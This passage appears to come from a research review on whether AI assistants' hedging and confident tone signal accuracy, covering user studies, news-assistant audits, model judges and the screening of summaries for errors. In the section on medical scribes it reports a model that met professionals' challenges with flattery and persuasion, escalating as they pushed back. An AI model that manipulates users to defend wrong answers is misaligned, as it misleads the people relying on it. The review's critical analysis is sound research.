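A second experiment varied the confidence each explanation expressed ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and its length. There were three lengths, the shortest being a single sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [B]." Readers' confidence closely followed the stated level. It also rose with length, although longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the single sentence.

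The longer versions changed more than tone. One question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together (the correct answer was velocity). The long, unsure explanation included the claim that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. Worse reasoning could therefore explain some of the drop in readers' confidence. Readers also responded to wording in the single-sentence versions, which avoid this problem.

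The researchers then kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, such as "not sure" on an answer with a low probability. In that subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones for all three models. This simulates an assistant that always matches its wording to its confidence, but no reader used one. People who did might learn to pay more attention to its hedges.

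Participants became better at judging the model's answers, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but lacked the knowledge to replace it. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people could look things up, which probably explains why hedges improved their final answers.

### Hedges in the right and wrong places

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested whether it matters which claims a model hedges. They used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and GPT-4.1 chooses one and places it. The person can't see the model's board, so they have to rely on its messages, such as a confirmation that the piece is in place.

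In the study, 210 adults in the United Kingdom read these exchanges from the person's point of view. They rated how sure the model sounded and chose whether to accept each placement, undo it, ask the model to explain, or give clearer instructions. The placements were the same in every version, and only 36% were correct.

| What participants saw | How sure it sounded (0–100) | Accepted right placements (%) | Accepted wrong placements (%) | Gap |
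|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 85.5 | 79.0 | 78.3 | 0.7 |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 85.7 | 78.6 | 57.1 | 21.5 |
| Description, with hedges on about half of the errors | 58.5 | 73.7 | 36.4 | 37.3 |
| Description, with hedges where the model was uncertain | 56.6 | 60.1 | 50.2 | 10.0 |
| Original message and a view of the board | 83.3 | 64.8 | 30.1 | 34.8 |

The two hedged versions sounded about equally unsure but had very different effects. In one, the researchers knew the correct pieces and hedged only the wrong placements, and people became much better at spotting errors. No real assistant could do this, because it would need to know which of its placements were wrong. In the other, the researchers added a hedge whenever the model's estimates of which piece the person meant were widely spread. On these placements, the model's confidence was no better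 than chance at distinguishing correct placements from wrong ones.

Those realistic hedges did more harm than good. Out of 100 placements, people would accept about 4 fewer wrong ones and 7 fewer right ones than with the descriptions alone. This comparison was exploratory, with 42 people in each group.

Random hedges helped in the medical experiment, so uninformative hedges don't always do harm. The results probably differ because the medical participants could search for the answer, whereas the puzzle participants had only the message. In the medical experiment, the group that saw first-person hedges did significantly better than the group that saw none. Poelitz and colleagues describe the study as finding that hedges did not improve accuracy, which is true when comparing hedged and unhedged answers within each group.

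The precise descriptions improved people's judgement without making the model sound less sure. A description such as "the blue spiral" gives readers something to compare with the instruction, so specific content can help them find errors even when tone doesn't.

### Trust and changes of belief

*Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) found that people trusted a model more when it deleted doubtful details or made them vaguer than when it highlighted them. The study showed 148 people biographical answers that contained some false details. In the vaguer versions, "Paris in 1950" became "another country in the 1950s". People rated the quality of the answers about as highly with the details deleted or made vaguer as with them highlighted.

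The extra trust may be deserved, because the edited answers contained fewer errors. But the researchers used human fact-checks to decide what to hide, and corrected the vague versions by hand. An automatic system would sometimes leave errors in and hide true details, and readers might trust its answers just as much. So higher trust is not evidence that a design helps people judge accuracy.

The effect of a confidence signal can also be short-lived. In *When Should I Trust This?* (October 2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues reported an experiment in which 5,151 people saw answers to questions about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Some participants also saw a confidence label or percentage, some saw information about sources, and some saw neither. Both kinds of signal slightly changed how accurate and trustworthy the answer seemed, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether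 the answer was right. People were sceptical of medical answers whichever signal they saw.

Most of these signals were part of the interface, so the result may not apply fully to the tone of the answer itself. It does fit an earlier finding by Rechkemmer and Yin, cited by Poelitz and colleagues, that a model's observed accuracy affects whether people accept its answers more than its stated confidence does. Someone reading an unchecked summary has no feedback on the model's accuracy, so tone may influence them more.

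The effect of a track record is also hard to isolate, because a change in belief could reflect the strength of the facts instead of trust in the AI. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) measures how far people's confidence moves towards the position of an AI persuader. One analysis compares the first disagreement, before the persuader has any record, with the last one, after it has built a helpful record. The persuader was right in 63% of the first disagreements and 49% of the last, so the researchers had to control for whether its position was true. Experiments on wording avoid this problem by keeping the answers the same.

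### One hedge, several meanings

Small changes in wording can change reliance a lot. *Relying on the Unreliable* measured how often people would rely on a trivia answer introduced by each of many phrases:

| Phrase | Relied on the answer (%) |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4 |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52 |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68 |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80 |
| "It's most likely it's" | 84 |
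| "I am certain it's" | 96 |

The phrases don't always rank as their dictionary meanings would suggest. The rates for "most likely" and "pretty sure" differ by 32 points, though few people would say that "most likely" expresses much more certainty. All of the published rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the smaller differences could reflect only a few people's answers.

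An average also hides disagreement among readers. If half of them rely on an answer that says "I'm pretty sure", the other half found the phrase too weak. Readers take the same hedge to mean different probabilities, so no single phrase can convey the right one to everyone.

Readers can also misinterpret confidence when it is given as a number. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users of AI chatbots, some took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was correct. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to.

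Norms also differ between languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. They read only the start of a model's reply, such as "I think it's...", and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up.

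Because the same people took part in both languages, differences in personality or experience are less likely to explain the results. Participants relied more on replies with every kind of marker, including hedges, in Japanese than in English. They relied on strongly worded replies 79% of the time in Japanese, compared with 66% in English, 62% in German and 55% in French.

Japanese speakers hedge more routinely than English speakers, so a hedge in Japanese may be weaker evidence of doubt. Models follow this norm to some extent. When the researchers prompted GPT-4o to include a marker of certainty, 59% of its markers in Japanese were weak, while most in English were moderate or strong. Japanese readers are also more willing to rely on hedged replies, which reduces any protection the weaker wording might give them against overconfident answers.

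Rathi and colleagues estimate the risk that a strongly worded answer is both wrong and relied on by multiplying how often people rely on strong wording by how often strongly worded answers are wrong. For GPT-4o in Japanese, this is 0.789 × 0.149, or about 12%, compared with about 7% in English. The calculation assumes that people rely on right and wrong answers equally often, and the two rates come from different sets of questions. Participants never saw the answers, so the experiment measures reliance on wording but can't show whether wording helps people detect errors.

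The researchers also note that people rely even more on plain answers than on answers with boosters, although plain answers can sound less sure. This may be because a booster reminds people that doubt is possible.

### Assertive text and human raters

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had models produce outputs that differed in assertiveness. They found that assertiveness skewed how often human annotators perceived factual errors, and that people's overall preference scores give too little weight to factuality.

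Research on whether tone predicts accuracy can mislead when annotators miss more errors in assertive text than in hedged text. As an invented example, suppose that an assertive text and a hedged text each contain 20 errors, and that annotators find 12 in the assertive text and 16 in the hedged one. The assertive text will appear more accurate only because its errors were harder to notice. Tests that compare answers with a fixed key are less prone to this problem than studies that ask people to judge factuality by reading.

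Evidence about polish is less direct, because the closest feature these experiments varied was length. Steyvers and colleagues found that length raised confidence without improving judgement. They also cite a study of scientific peer review in which people found longer reviews more persuasive and informative, even though the information was the same. Both results suggest that people take visible effort as a sign of quality, but neither study tested whether smoother prose makes a reviewer miss a wrong date or a dropped condition.

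### Model judges

Many researchers now use language models to grade other models' answers, and tone can sway these judges too. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2025), Lee and colleagues had judges score single answers and choose between pairs of answers, with and without phrases expressing certainty or doubt. All of the judges, including GPT-4o, were biased against answers with such phrases, and the bias was stronger against phrases expressing doubt.

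Boosters also lowered scores, so the pattern only partly fits a simple bias toward confidence. It resembles the human preference for plain answers in the reliance experiments. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, which are trained on rater preferences, also penalised hedges.

A judge's bias against hedged answers can make one of two equally accurate models appear better. Suppose two models each get 70 of 100 answers right, and one hedges 30 of its right answers while the other hedges none. If the judge wrongly rejects a tenth of hedged right answers and makes no other mistakes, the hedging model scores 67 and the other scores 70. A developer who trusted the judge would then have a reason to remove the hedges.

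The grading instructions may limit this effect if they include the correct answer and tell the judge to disregard hedging, as those of Tao and colleagues do. A judge without an answer key has to decide for itself whether the claim is correct, so tone can influence the verdict more. Even with a key, the judge may not follow the instruction to disregard hedging.

Models might respond to more than hedges and boosters. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) sets out a way to test how models respond to the same claim when its grammatical form, the kind of evidence the speaker gives, the speaker's certainty and the tone vary. The paper also cites Xu and colleagues (2024), who found that persuasive tone substantially influences language models, much as it does people.

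Anyone who uses a model judge can run a simple version of this test by giving it each answer twice, once plain and once with a hedge. If the score changes while the claim stays the same, the wording is affecting the score.

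## Audits of deployed assistants

The experiments on readers and judges mostly used answers that researchers had selected or edited. Audits test products as the public uses them, with web search, citations and the company's hidden instructions, and people check the replies. An audit can show that a real product makes errors without warning users, and roughly how often.

Whether a product's tone predicts accuracy depends on how both its right and wrong answers sound. Suppose 90% of its wrong answers sound confident. If 90% of its right answers do too, tone doesn't predict accuracy. If all of its right answers sound confident, every hedged answer is wrong. If only 60% do, confident answers are more likely to be wrong than hedged ones.

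### News excerpts and AI search tools

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools, including ChatGPT, Perplexity, Copilot, Gemini and two versions of Grok. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar (2025) published the results that March as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* in Columbia Journalism Review. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

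The researchers graded the 1,600 responses by hand. A response was fully correct only if it gave the right article, publisher and URL, so one that named the right article but gave the wrong URL was graded "partially incorrect". Overall, the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

Most of the tools rarely used phrases such as "it appears" or "might", or admitted that they couldn't find the article. The published report gives counts of such responses only for ChatGPT, which misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, signalled doubt in 15 responses and never declined to answer.

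Even if all 15 doubtful responses were wrong, ChatGPT's wording flagged only 11% of its errors and left at least 119 without a warning. The article doesn't say how many of the 15 were wrong, so the true share could be lower. The table shows three possibilities, counting the other 66 responses as right and treating any sign of doubt as a flag:

| Where the 15 doubtful responses fell | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | AUROC |
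|---|---|---|---|
| All on wrong answers | 15 of 134 (11%) | 0 of 66 | 0.56 |
| Spread about evenly | 10 of 134 (7%) | 5 of 66 (8%) | 0.50 |
| All on right answers | 0 of 134 | 15 of 66 (23%) | 0.39 |

The counts don't show how many of the 15 responses in which ChatGPT expressed doubt were wrong, but even if all of them were, the doubt would have been of limited use. Checking those 15 responses would find at most 15 errors, while checking 15 picked at random would find about ten. Even this best case is little better than the near-chance scores that Tao and colleagues found for most models with an ordinary prompt. A finer measure of tone might do better, since the other 185 responses may not all have sounded equally confident.

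The paid products Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 answered more queries correctly than the free Perplexity and Grok 2, but they also gave more wrong answers, mainly because they declined less often. Of the eight assistants, only Copilot declined more questions than it answered.

Readers could also check an answer by following its links. For Grok 3, 154 of the 200 citations led to error pages, and more than half of Gemini's responses had broken or made-up links. But a dead link doesn't prove that the rest of an answer is wrong, because Grok often gave a made-up address even when it had identified the right article.

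The error rates are weak evidence about everyday use. Few people paste in an excerpt to find out where it came from, and some publishers blocked the tools' crawlers (programs that collect web pages). The researchers also ran each query only once and warn that repeating it would probably produce different answers.

### News answers from four assistants

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, tested how assistants answer questions about the news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions came from real audiences and included "Is Trump starting a trade war?" and "Is Türkiye in the EU?" Before each question, the broadcaster asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting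 where possible.

Journalists from the broadcasters graded 2,709 responses on accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising, and whether they separated opinion from fact. The possible grades were no issues, some issues, and significant issues, meaning ones that could materially mislead a user. The journalists knew the subject matter well, but their employers had a stake in the outcome.

The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of responses. A true claim with an irrelevant link can count as an issue, so this figure is not the share of responses that contained a false statement. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of responses, and Gemini's rate of 72% pushed up that average. Significant accuracy problems, including misquotations, affected 20% of responses, and the rate varied little among the four assistants (18% to 22%).

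None of the grading criteria covered tone, but the report separately gives examples of over-confidence. Gemini told a Portuguese broadcaster that the idea of NASA astronauts being stuck in space "is a misconception", although two had spent about nine months on the space station after their spacecraft malfunctioned. In another case, an evaluator complained that Gemini tried to fill a gap with explanation where a good journalist would have said "we don't know".

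The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion guide, lists "over-confident tone" as a separate kind of failure, defined as a tone likely to mislead users about how much certainty the available facts warrant. A grader has to judge the facts before applying that label, so an answer the facts fully support can't be over-confident, however sure it sounds. Counting over-confident answers therefore wouldn't show whether confident answers are more or less accurate than others.

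The broadcasters have already graded good and bad responses from the same assistants. If other people rated how sure each response sounded, without seeing its grades, the audit could compare confident tone with accuracy. For now, its clearest evidence about where errors occur is the difference between questions. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of responses to the trade war question had significant issues, compared with 9% of responses about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

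The assistants refused to answer only 17 (0.5%) of the 3,113 questions, which included extra ones on local topics. The refusal rate in the BBC's first study, published in February 2025, was 3%. The EBU also cites tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which chatbots' non-response rate fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later. NewsGuard blames this change for an increase in false information.

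The BBC's own results complicate that explanation. Refusals in its set of responses fell from 13 to one between the two rounds, but the share of responses with significant issues also fell, from 51% to 37%. Accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, but that change could be due to chance, since the first round had only 362 responses and the second had 237. The product versions also changed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of fewer refusals.

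A smaller repeat in Poland produced similar error rates. Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, describes the test, whose results the press research company Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa presented in January 2026. The company put 60 questions to each of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, and found significant errors in 46% of responses and serious accuracy problems in 19%. Significant errors appeared in 33% of responses on topics from national newspapers and 60% of responses on topics such as health and gardening from specialist magazines. The published results contain no measure of tone.

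When the EBU (2025) announced the 2025 study, it said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* still cited the October 2025 figures, which describe products from mid-2025 that companies have since updated.

### Answers from supplied documents

Giving an assistant the documents removes some of the difficulty of finding sources. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested this setup with 300 documents about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States, nearly all news articles or legal documents. They asked five questions, from a broad one about the main arguments for a ban to one about details of particular court cases, and supplied 10, 100 or all 300 documents.

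The study covered ChatGPT with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from uploaded documents with citations. The researchers collected 40 responses in July and August 2025, and one researcher checked every sentence. Twelve responses contained at least one hallucination, which included any claim the documents didn't support. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM.

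NotebookLM's figure represents only two of 15 responses, so its advantage could be due to chance. (The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether ChatGPT or Gemini produced 10 responses and which produced 15. Its other counts imply 36 hallucinations in all, which fits 10 for ChatGPT.)

A few responses contained made-up quotations, but most errors were unsupported interpretations. The assistants described an article as "written for a general audience" or a filing as "intended for legal practitioners" with no basis in the documents. They also dropped attributions and stated opinions as fact, such as a senator's view of TikTok's dangers.

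Rewriting experiments measure changes such as the removal of "may", but removing "the senator said" can raise a statement's certainty just as much. A search for lost hedges would miss this change, because the original statement may not have contained a hedge. Adding a hedge doesn't necessarily fix the problem. Some responses used "is seen as" without saying who held the view, which sounded more cautious but still hid the source of the opinion.

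Hagar and colleagues call these errors "interpretive overconfidence", but they identified them by checking whether the documents supported the claims, not by rating tone. The study shows that unsupported claims appeared in authoritative prose. It cannot show whether supported claims sounded any different, because the researchers did not rate how confident the 28 responses without hallucinations sounded.

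The researchers conclude that names and facts are likely to be accurate and that interpretation and attribution need closer checking. They treat their error rates as indicative only, because the study covered one topic and used one annotator.

### Medical scribes and the claim of growing confidence

The May 2026 Axios headline *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* implies that assistants have come to sound more confident over time. The article includes no measurements of tone for earlier or current products, and the research it describes is about how people work with AI output.

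In a study that Axios attributes to Harvard, professionals at Boston Consulting Group challenged a model's answers that they believed were wrong. The model responded with flattery and other persuasion techniques, and used them more as the professionals pushed back. Axios calls this "persuasion bombing". If a model defends its errors this way, its continued confidence after a challenge is poor evidence that it was right. A fair test would also challenge correct answers, which a model should defend, but Axios does not mention any such challenges. The article also describes a March 2026 paper which found that service workers neglected to check AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

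In the medical example, first-year students at the Yale School of Medicine revised their own clinical notes with the help of AI drafts. The students generally maintained the quality of their notes, but the AI notes often left out important details, such as how long symptoms had lasted. Two-thirds of the students found the AI notes "helpful as a first draft". Axios does not report the number of notes, the rate of omissions, or any ratings of tone.

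As with other summaries, the tone of a note doesn't show what is missing. If a patient has had a cough for six weeks and the note reads only "The patient has a cough", the sentence is true and its confident tone is justified, but the note omits how long the cough has lasted.

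## Expressed certainty as a screening signal for summaries

A reviewer with the source document can check any sentence of a summary against it, but may have time to check only one in ten. Tone would be a quick way to choose which ones, because a program can mark every hedge without the source. How useful this is depends on how many errors the hedged sentences contain and how many are in the rest.

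### An example with 1,000 sentences

Suppose that a batch of summaries has 1,000 sentences, of which 50 are wrong, and that hedges appear in 10 of the wrong sentences and 95 of the correct ones. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Wrong | Correct | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 10 | 95 | 105 | 9.5% |
| Not hedged | 40 | 855 | 895 | 4.5% |
| All | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 5.0% |

A reviewer who checks the 105 hedged sentences finds 10 errors, about twice as many as the five or so expected in 105 sentences picked at random. Hedging therefore helps the reviewer find errors. But the 895 unchecked sentences still contain 40 errors. Their error rate is 4.5%, slightly below the 5% for the whole batch, so the reviewer has little reason to trust them more than before.

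An error rate of 5% is realistic for some summaries. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 label the sentences in medical summaries by Llama 3.3 70B. The share of sentences that the source did not support ranged from 4.4% to 8.5% across five kinds of document.

The example is easy to adapt. If $e$ is the share of sentences that are wrong, $s$ the share of wrong sentences with a hedge, and $f$ the share of correct sentences with a hedge, then the reviewer checks a share $es+(1-e)f$ of the text. Compared with a random check of the same size, the number of errors found is higher by a factor of

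$$G=\frac{s}{es+(1-e)f}.$$

In the example, $G$ is 0.20/0.105, or 1.9. These are the results for 1,000 sentences with other values:

| Error rate | Hedged, wrong / correct | Sentences checked | Errors found | Errors in a random check | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% / 10% | 105 | 10 | 5.3 | 40 |
| 1% | 20% / 10% | 101 | 2 | 1.0 | 8 |
| 20% | 20% / 10% | 120 | 40 | 24.0 | 160 |
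| 5% | 40% / 10% | 115 | 20 | 5.8 | 30 |
| 5% | 60% / 10% | 125 | 30 | 6.3 | 20 |
| 5% | 4% / 10% | 97 | 2 | 4.9 | 48 |

A different error rate changes the number of errors found but not the share, which stays at 20% as long as $s$ doesn't change. At an error rate of 1%, the reviewer reads 101 sentences to find two errors. At an error rate of 20%, the reviewer finds 40 errors, but nearly one in five of the unchecked sentences is wrong.

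A stronger signal helps much more. If 60% of the wrong sentences had a hedge, 125 checks would find 30 of the 50 errors. The AUROC would be 0.75, compared with 0.55 in the original example. In Tao and colleagues' tests of one-sentence answers, the average AUROC with an ordinary prompt was 0.56. If summaries behave like those answers, a reviewer should expect something closer to the weak signal.

In the last row, checking hedged sentences is worse than checking sentences at random. This could happen if most hedges in a summary are copied faithfully from the source, while most errors are in sentences where the source's hedge was dropped.

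### Checking the most assertive sentences

Advice to distrust confident language leads to the opposite rule of checking the sentences that sound surest. In the original example, the 895 sentences without a hedge contain 40 of the 50 errors, but they also make up almost 90% of the text. A reviewer who checks 105 of them at random will find 4.7 errors on average, slightly fewer than in 105 random sentences from the whole batch.

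Checking only assertive sentences saves little work here, even if they contain every error. If the 895 assertive sentences contained all 50 errors, checking 105 of them at random would find 5.9 errors on average. In general, if assertive sentences make up a share $a$ of the text, checking only those sentences finds at most $1/a$ times as many errors as checking the same number from the whole text. That limit is only 1.1 when 90% of sentences are assertive, but 2.5 when 40% are.

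The rule is therefore more useful for heavily hedged material. In the earlier example of a source that hedged half of its findings, 26 of the summary's statements were assertive, and they included 8 of the summary's 10 errors. A random selection of 26 statements would include 6.5 errors on average.

Checking only sentences with boosters would be less work, but it would miss errors such as changing "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia", which removes a hedge without adding a booster. A finer tone score could in principle rank the plain assertions, but the classifiers tested in *From 'May' to 'Is'* gave most of them similarly high scores.

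### What researchers have tested

Searches found no study that used tone to choose summary sentences for human review and counted the errors this caught. The closest evidence comes from tests of other uncertainty scores on summaries and from studies of selective review in question answering.

*Can We Trust the Performance Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared 14 uncertainty scores on summaries by GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and an older model, BART. The scores use information such as token probabilities, internal activations and differences among repeated outputs, and none measures tone.

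The researchers judged each score by its prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how well it puts good summaries ahead of bad ones. One takes the summaries in order, starting with the most certain, and keeps a running total of their risk, where 0 is the best summary in the set and 1 the worst. The average of the running totals is called PR, and

$$\mathrm{PRR}=\frac{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{score}}-\mathrm{PR}_{\text{random}}}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{best}}-\mathrm{PR}_{\text{random}}}.$$

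Suppose four summaries have risks of 0, 0.44, 0.53 and 1. In the best order, the running totals are 0, 0.44, 0.97 and 1.97, which average 0.845. Random orders average 1.231. An uncertainty score that wrongly puts the worst summary second gives totals of 0, 1, 1.44 and 1.97, which average 1.103. Its PRR is about 0.33. A perfect order has a PRR of 1, random orders have an average PRR of 0, and an order worse than random has a negative PRR.

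The risks have to come from some measure of summary quality, and He and colleagues tried 31. The choice of measure could reverse the result, even between two automatic measures of factual consistency applied to the same summaries. For Llama 2's summaries of emails, they compared six uncertainty scores that use the model's internals. One was the model's own judgement of whether its output was true. It was the best of the six when the risks came from SummaC, with a PRR of 0.10, and the worst when they came from UniEval's consistency score, with a PRR of −0.38.

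The study also used human labels for 100 dialogue summaries, and the uncertainty scores often failed to beat a random order. The models are old and each experiment ran only once, but the disagreement between quality measures is a problem for newer models too. A convincing test of tone would have to count errors that people have confirmed, because a good result against one automatic measure might disappear with another.

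Scores based on repeated answers have also had limited success with individual sentences. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) tested them on longer texts in ten combinations of model and dataset. The best AUROC for detecting false sentences was 0.716, and the scores consistently worked better on individual claims. One likely reason is that a sentence can combine a well-supported claim with a doubtful one.

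Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, measured what a reviewer with limited time would gain. Three open models with 8 to 9 billion parameters answered numerical questions about excerpts from company filings. This resembles summarization in that the facts were in the prompt, but each answer was a single number that a program could grade. Wang then ranked the answers by how doubtful they appeared and counted the errors near the top. These are the shares of all errors found for Qwen3-8B, which got about 30% of the questions wrong:

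| Answers reviewed | Random order | Model's own true-or-false judgement | Classifier on internal activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 22% | 27% |
| 20% | 20% | 37% | 45% |
| 30% | 30% | 50% | 58% |

By this standard, the hedges in the 1,000-sentence example are a respectable signal. A reader who checks only the hedged sentences reads 10.5% of the text and finds 20% of the errors, about as many as the same amount of checking would find in Wang's test if guided by the model's own judgement. But that judgement is not a measure of tone, and Wang cautions that the findings may not extend to free-text answers, so any estimate for summaries is an inference.

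The classifier did better, but it needs access to the model's activations, which commercial services don't usually provide. It also needs labelled training answers for each task. When Wang trained it on one set of financial questions and tested it on another, its AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16.

### Other ways to choose sentences

A reviewer who can use more than the summary's wording has several alternatives:

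| What to check first | What this requires | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged sentences | The summary | Errors where the model has expressed doubt | Errors in plain assertions |
| Sentences surer or less sure than the source | The source, and a way to match its claims to the summary's | Dropped or added hedges | Wrong facts stated with the right certainty |
| Sentences without support in the source | The source, and a person or capable model to compare them | Invented, altered and contradicted claims | False claims copied from the source |
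| Claims that change between repeated summaries | The source, the summarizing model and several runs | Details the model is unsure of | Errors the model repeats every time |
| Sentences where an error would do most harm | Knowledge of how people will use the summary | Any kind of error in those sentences, if the reviewer consults the source | Errors elsewhere |

Comparing a summary's certainty with its source's solves the main problem with judging by tone alone, because "possible" is an error only if the source stated the claim as certain. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026) proposes untested rules that would send a summary to a person when it lacks particular wording, such as a word for the severity or location of a finding.

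The model judge in *From 'May' to 'Is'* could make such comparisons automatically, but it has been validated only on pairs in which the source and the rewrite express the same claim. It would need separate testing on summary sentences that merge three source sentences. The comparison would also miss most kinds of factual error. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) uses a judge to check summaries of financial texts for ten kinds of error, including wrong names, wrong numbers, invented causes and reversed negations. Of the ten, only omitted qualifiers clearly concern certainty, though over-generalisation is closely related.

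Checking every claim against the source covers many more errors, and a model can do the first pass. Bedi and colleagues built a system that does this for medical summaries:

1. GPT-5-mini compares each summary sentence with the source and rates it as supported, partly supported or unsupported. It does this five times, and the system averages the ratings as 1, 0.5 or 0.
2. The system flags a sentence if its average is at or below a threshold, $\lambda$.
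3. A set of labelled documents determines the threshold. Let $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ be the share of the $n$ labelled summaries that contain at least one unflagged error. The system uses the lowest threshold for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R}(\lambda)+\frac{1}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.15, the expected share of new summaries with an unflagged error is at most 15%, provided the new documents resemble the labelled ones. The tests gave these results:

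| Summaries of | Sentences with errors | Sentences flagged | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor–patient conversations | 4.4% | 13.7% | 87.5% |
| Hospital stays | 6.1% | 13.5% | 85.7% |
| Chest X-ray findings | 6.6% | 24.4% | 82.9% |
| Sets of notes before discharge | 8.5% | 22.6% | 94.9% |
| Biomedical articles | 4.4% | 7.7% | 86.2% |

At the rates for doctor–patient conversations, a reviewer given 1,000 sentences containing 50 errors would check 137 sentences and find about 44 of the errors. Checking the 105 hedged sentences turned up 10 errors.

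The real advantage may be smaller because GPT-5 supplied the labels and a related model, GPT-5-mini, did the flagging, so the two could make the same mistakes. But clinicians also labelled 46 documents, and the system flagged 73 of the 83 unsupported sentences they identified. The method also needs a capable judge. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, met the same target only by flagging every sentence.

Automatic checks may be less reliable outside English. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* tested several ways of using a large Qwen model to judge whether news summaries in eight other languages were faithful. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 64% to 75%, where guessing would score 50%. The best result for Amharic was 65%.

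Checking summaries by hand is slower, but links to the source can help. In the pilot study for *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, summaries of heart failure patients' records linked key details to the original documents. Physicians who relied on these summaries often finished their review tasks faster, with no loss of accuracy.

If several summaries of the same document give different dates, at least one date is probably wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that a date is right. In Wang's study, about 19 of every 100 answers from Qwen3-8B were wrong even though eight further attempts all gave the same answer. These repeated errors made up nearly two-thirds of the model's wrong answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share was about one in eight, so the value of repetition depends heavily on the model. Repeated summaries also include different facts,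 so a detail that appears in only one may still be correct.

The consequences of an error can matter more than the difference in error rates between hedged and unhedged sentences. In the 1,000-sentence example, 9.5% of hedged sentences are wrong, compared with 4.5% of unhedged ones. Suppose an unhedged sentence says which side of the body to operate on, and an error there would be 100 times as harmful as an error in a hedged remark about diet. The expected harm from the unhedged sentence is still about 47 times as great.

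Some serious errors also cluster in a few kinds of detail. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* examined summaries of reports on mechanical thrombectomy, a procedure that removes a blood clot from a vessel. Four models had hallucination rates of 23% to 25%. Of the hallucinations, 45% gave the wrong side and another 31% gave the wrong reopened vessel. Checking those two details in every summary, however confident it sounded, would therefore cover about three-quarters of the hallucinations.

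Reviewers can prioritize checking expressed certainty where it affects a decision. For example, a reviewer might check whether a summary dropped the word "possible" from any diagnosis, but ignore the same omission in a remark about image quality.

### Omissions

None of the tone-based rules can find a fact that the summary leaves out. Ranking by consequence doesn't help either if the reviewer ranks only the sentences in the summary. Finding omissions means starting from the source and checking whether its important information appears in the summary.

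In *Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries*, Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues (2025) treat detecting omissions as a separate problem from detecting invented facts. Their method for French medical texts looks for signs of missing content by comparing the source and the summary using small word-embedding models, which represent words as numbers. It does not need a large language model.

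Bedi and colleagues' system also has a separate check for omissions. GPT-5-mini rates how important each source sentence is and how well the summary covers it, and the system shows the reviewer the sentences that seem important but missing from the summary. This check found about 90% of the omissions labelled by GPT-5, but the reviewer often had to read most of the source sentences. The share was between 62% and 72% for hospital stays, notes before discharge and biomedical articles, and 26% for X-ray findings.

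In a small experiment, three clinicians completed 75 reviews, about half of them with the system's flags. Without the flags, they highlighted 50% of the omissions. With the flags, the clinicians and the system together identified 79%, and the reviews took no longer. The study did not show that the final summaries were better. Clinicians also edited unsupported sentences at similar rates whether or not the system had flagged them, so a correct flag doesn't guarantee a correction.

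### Testing a tone signal on labelled summaries

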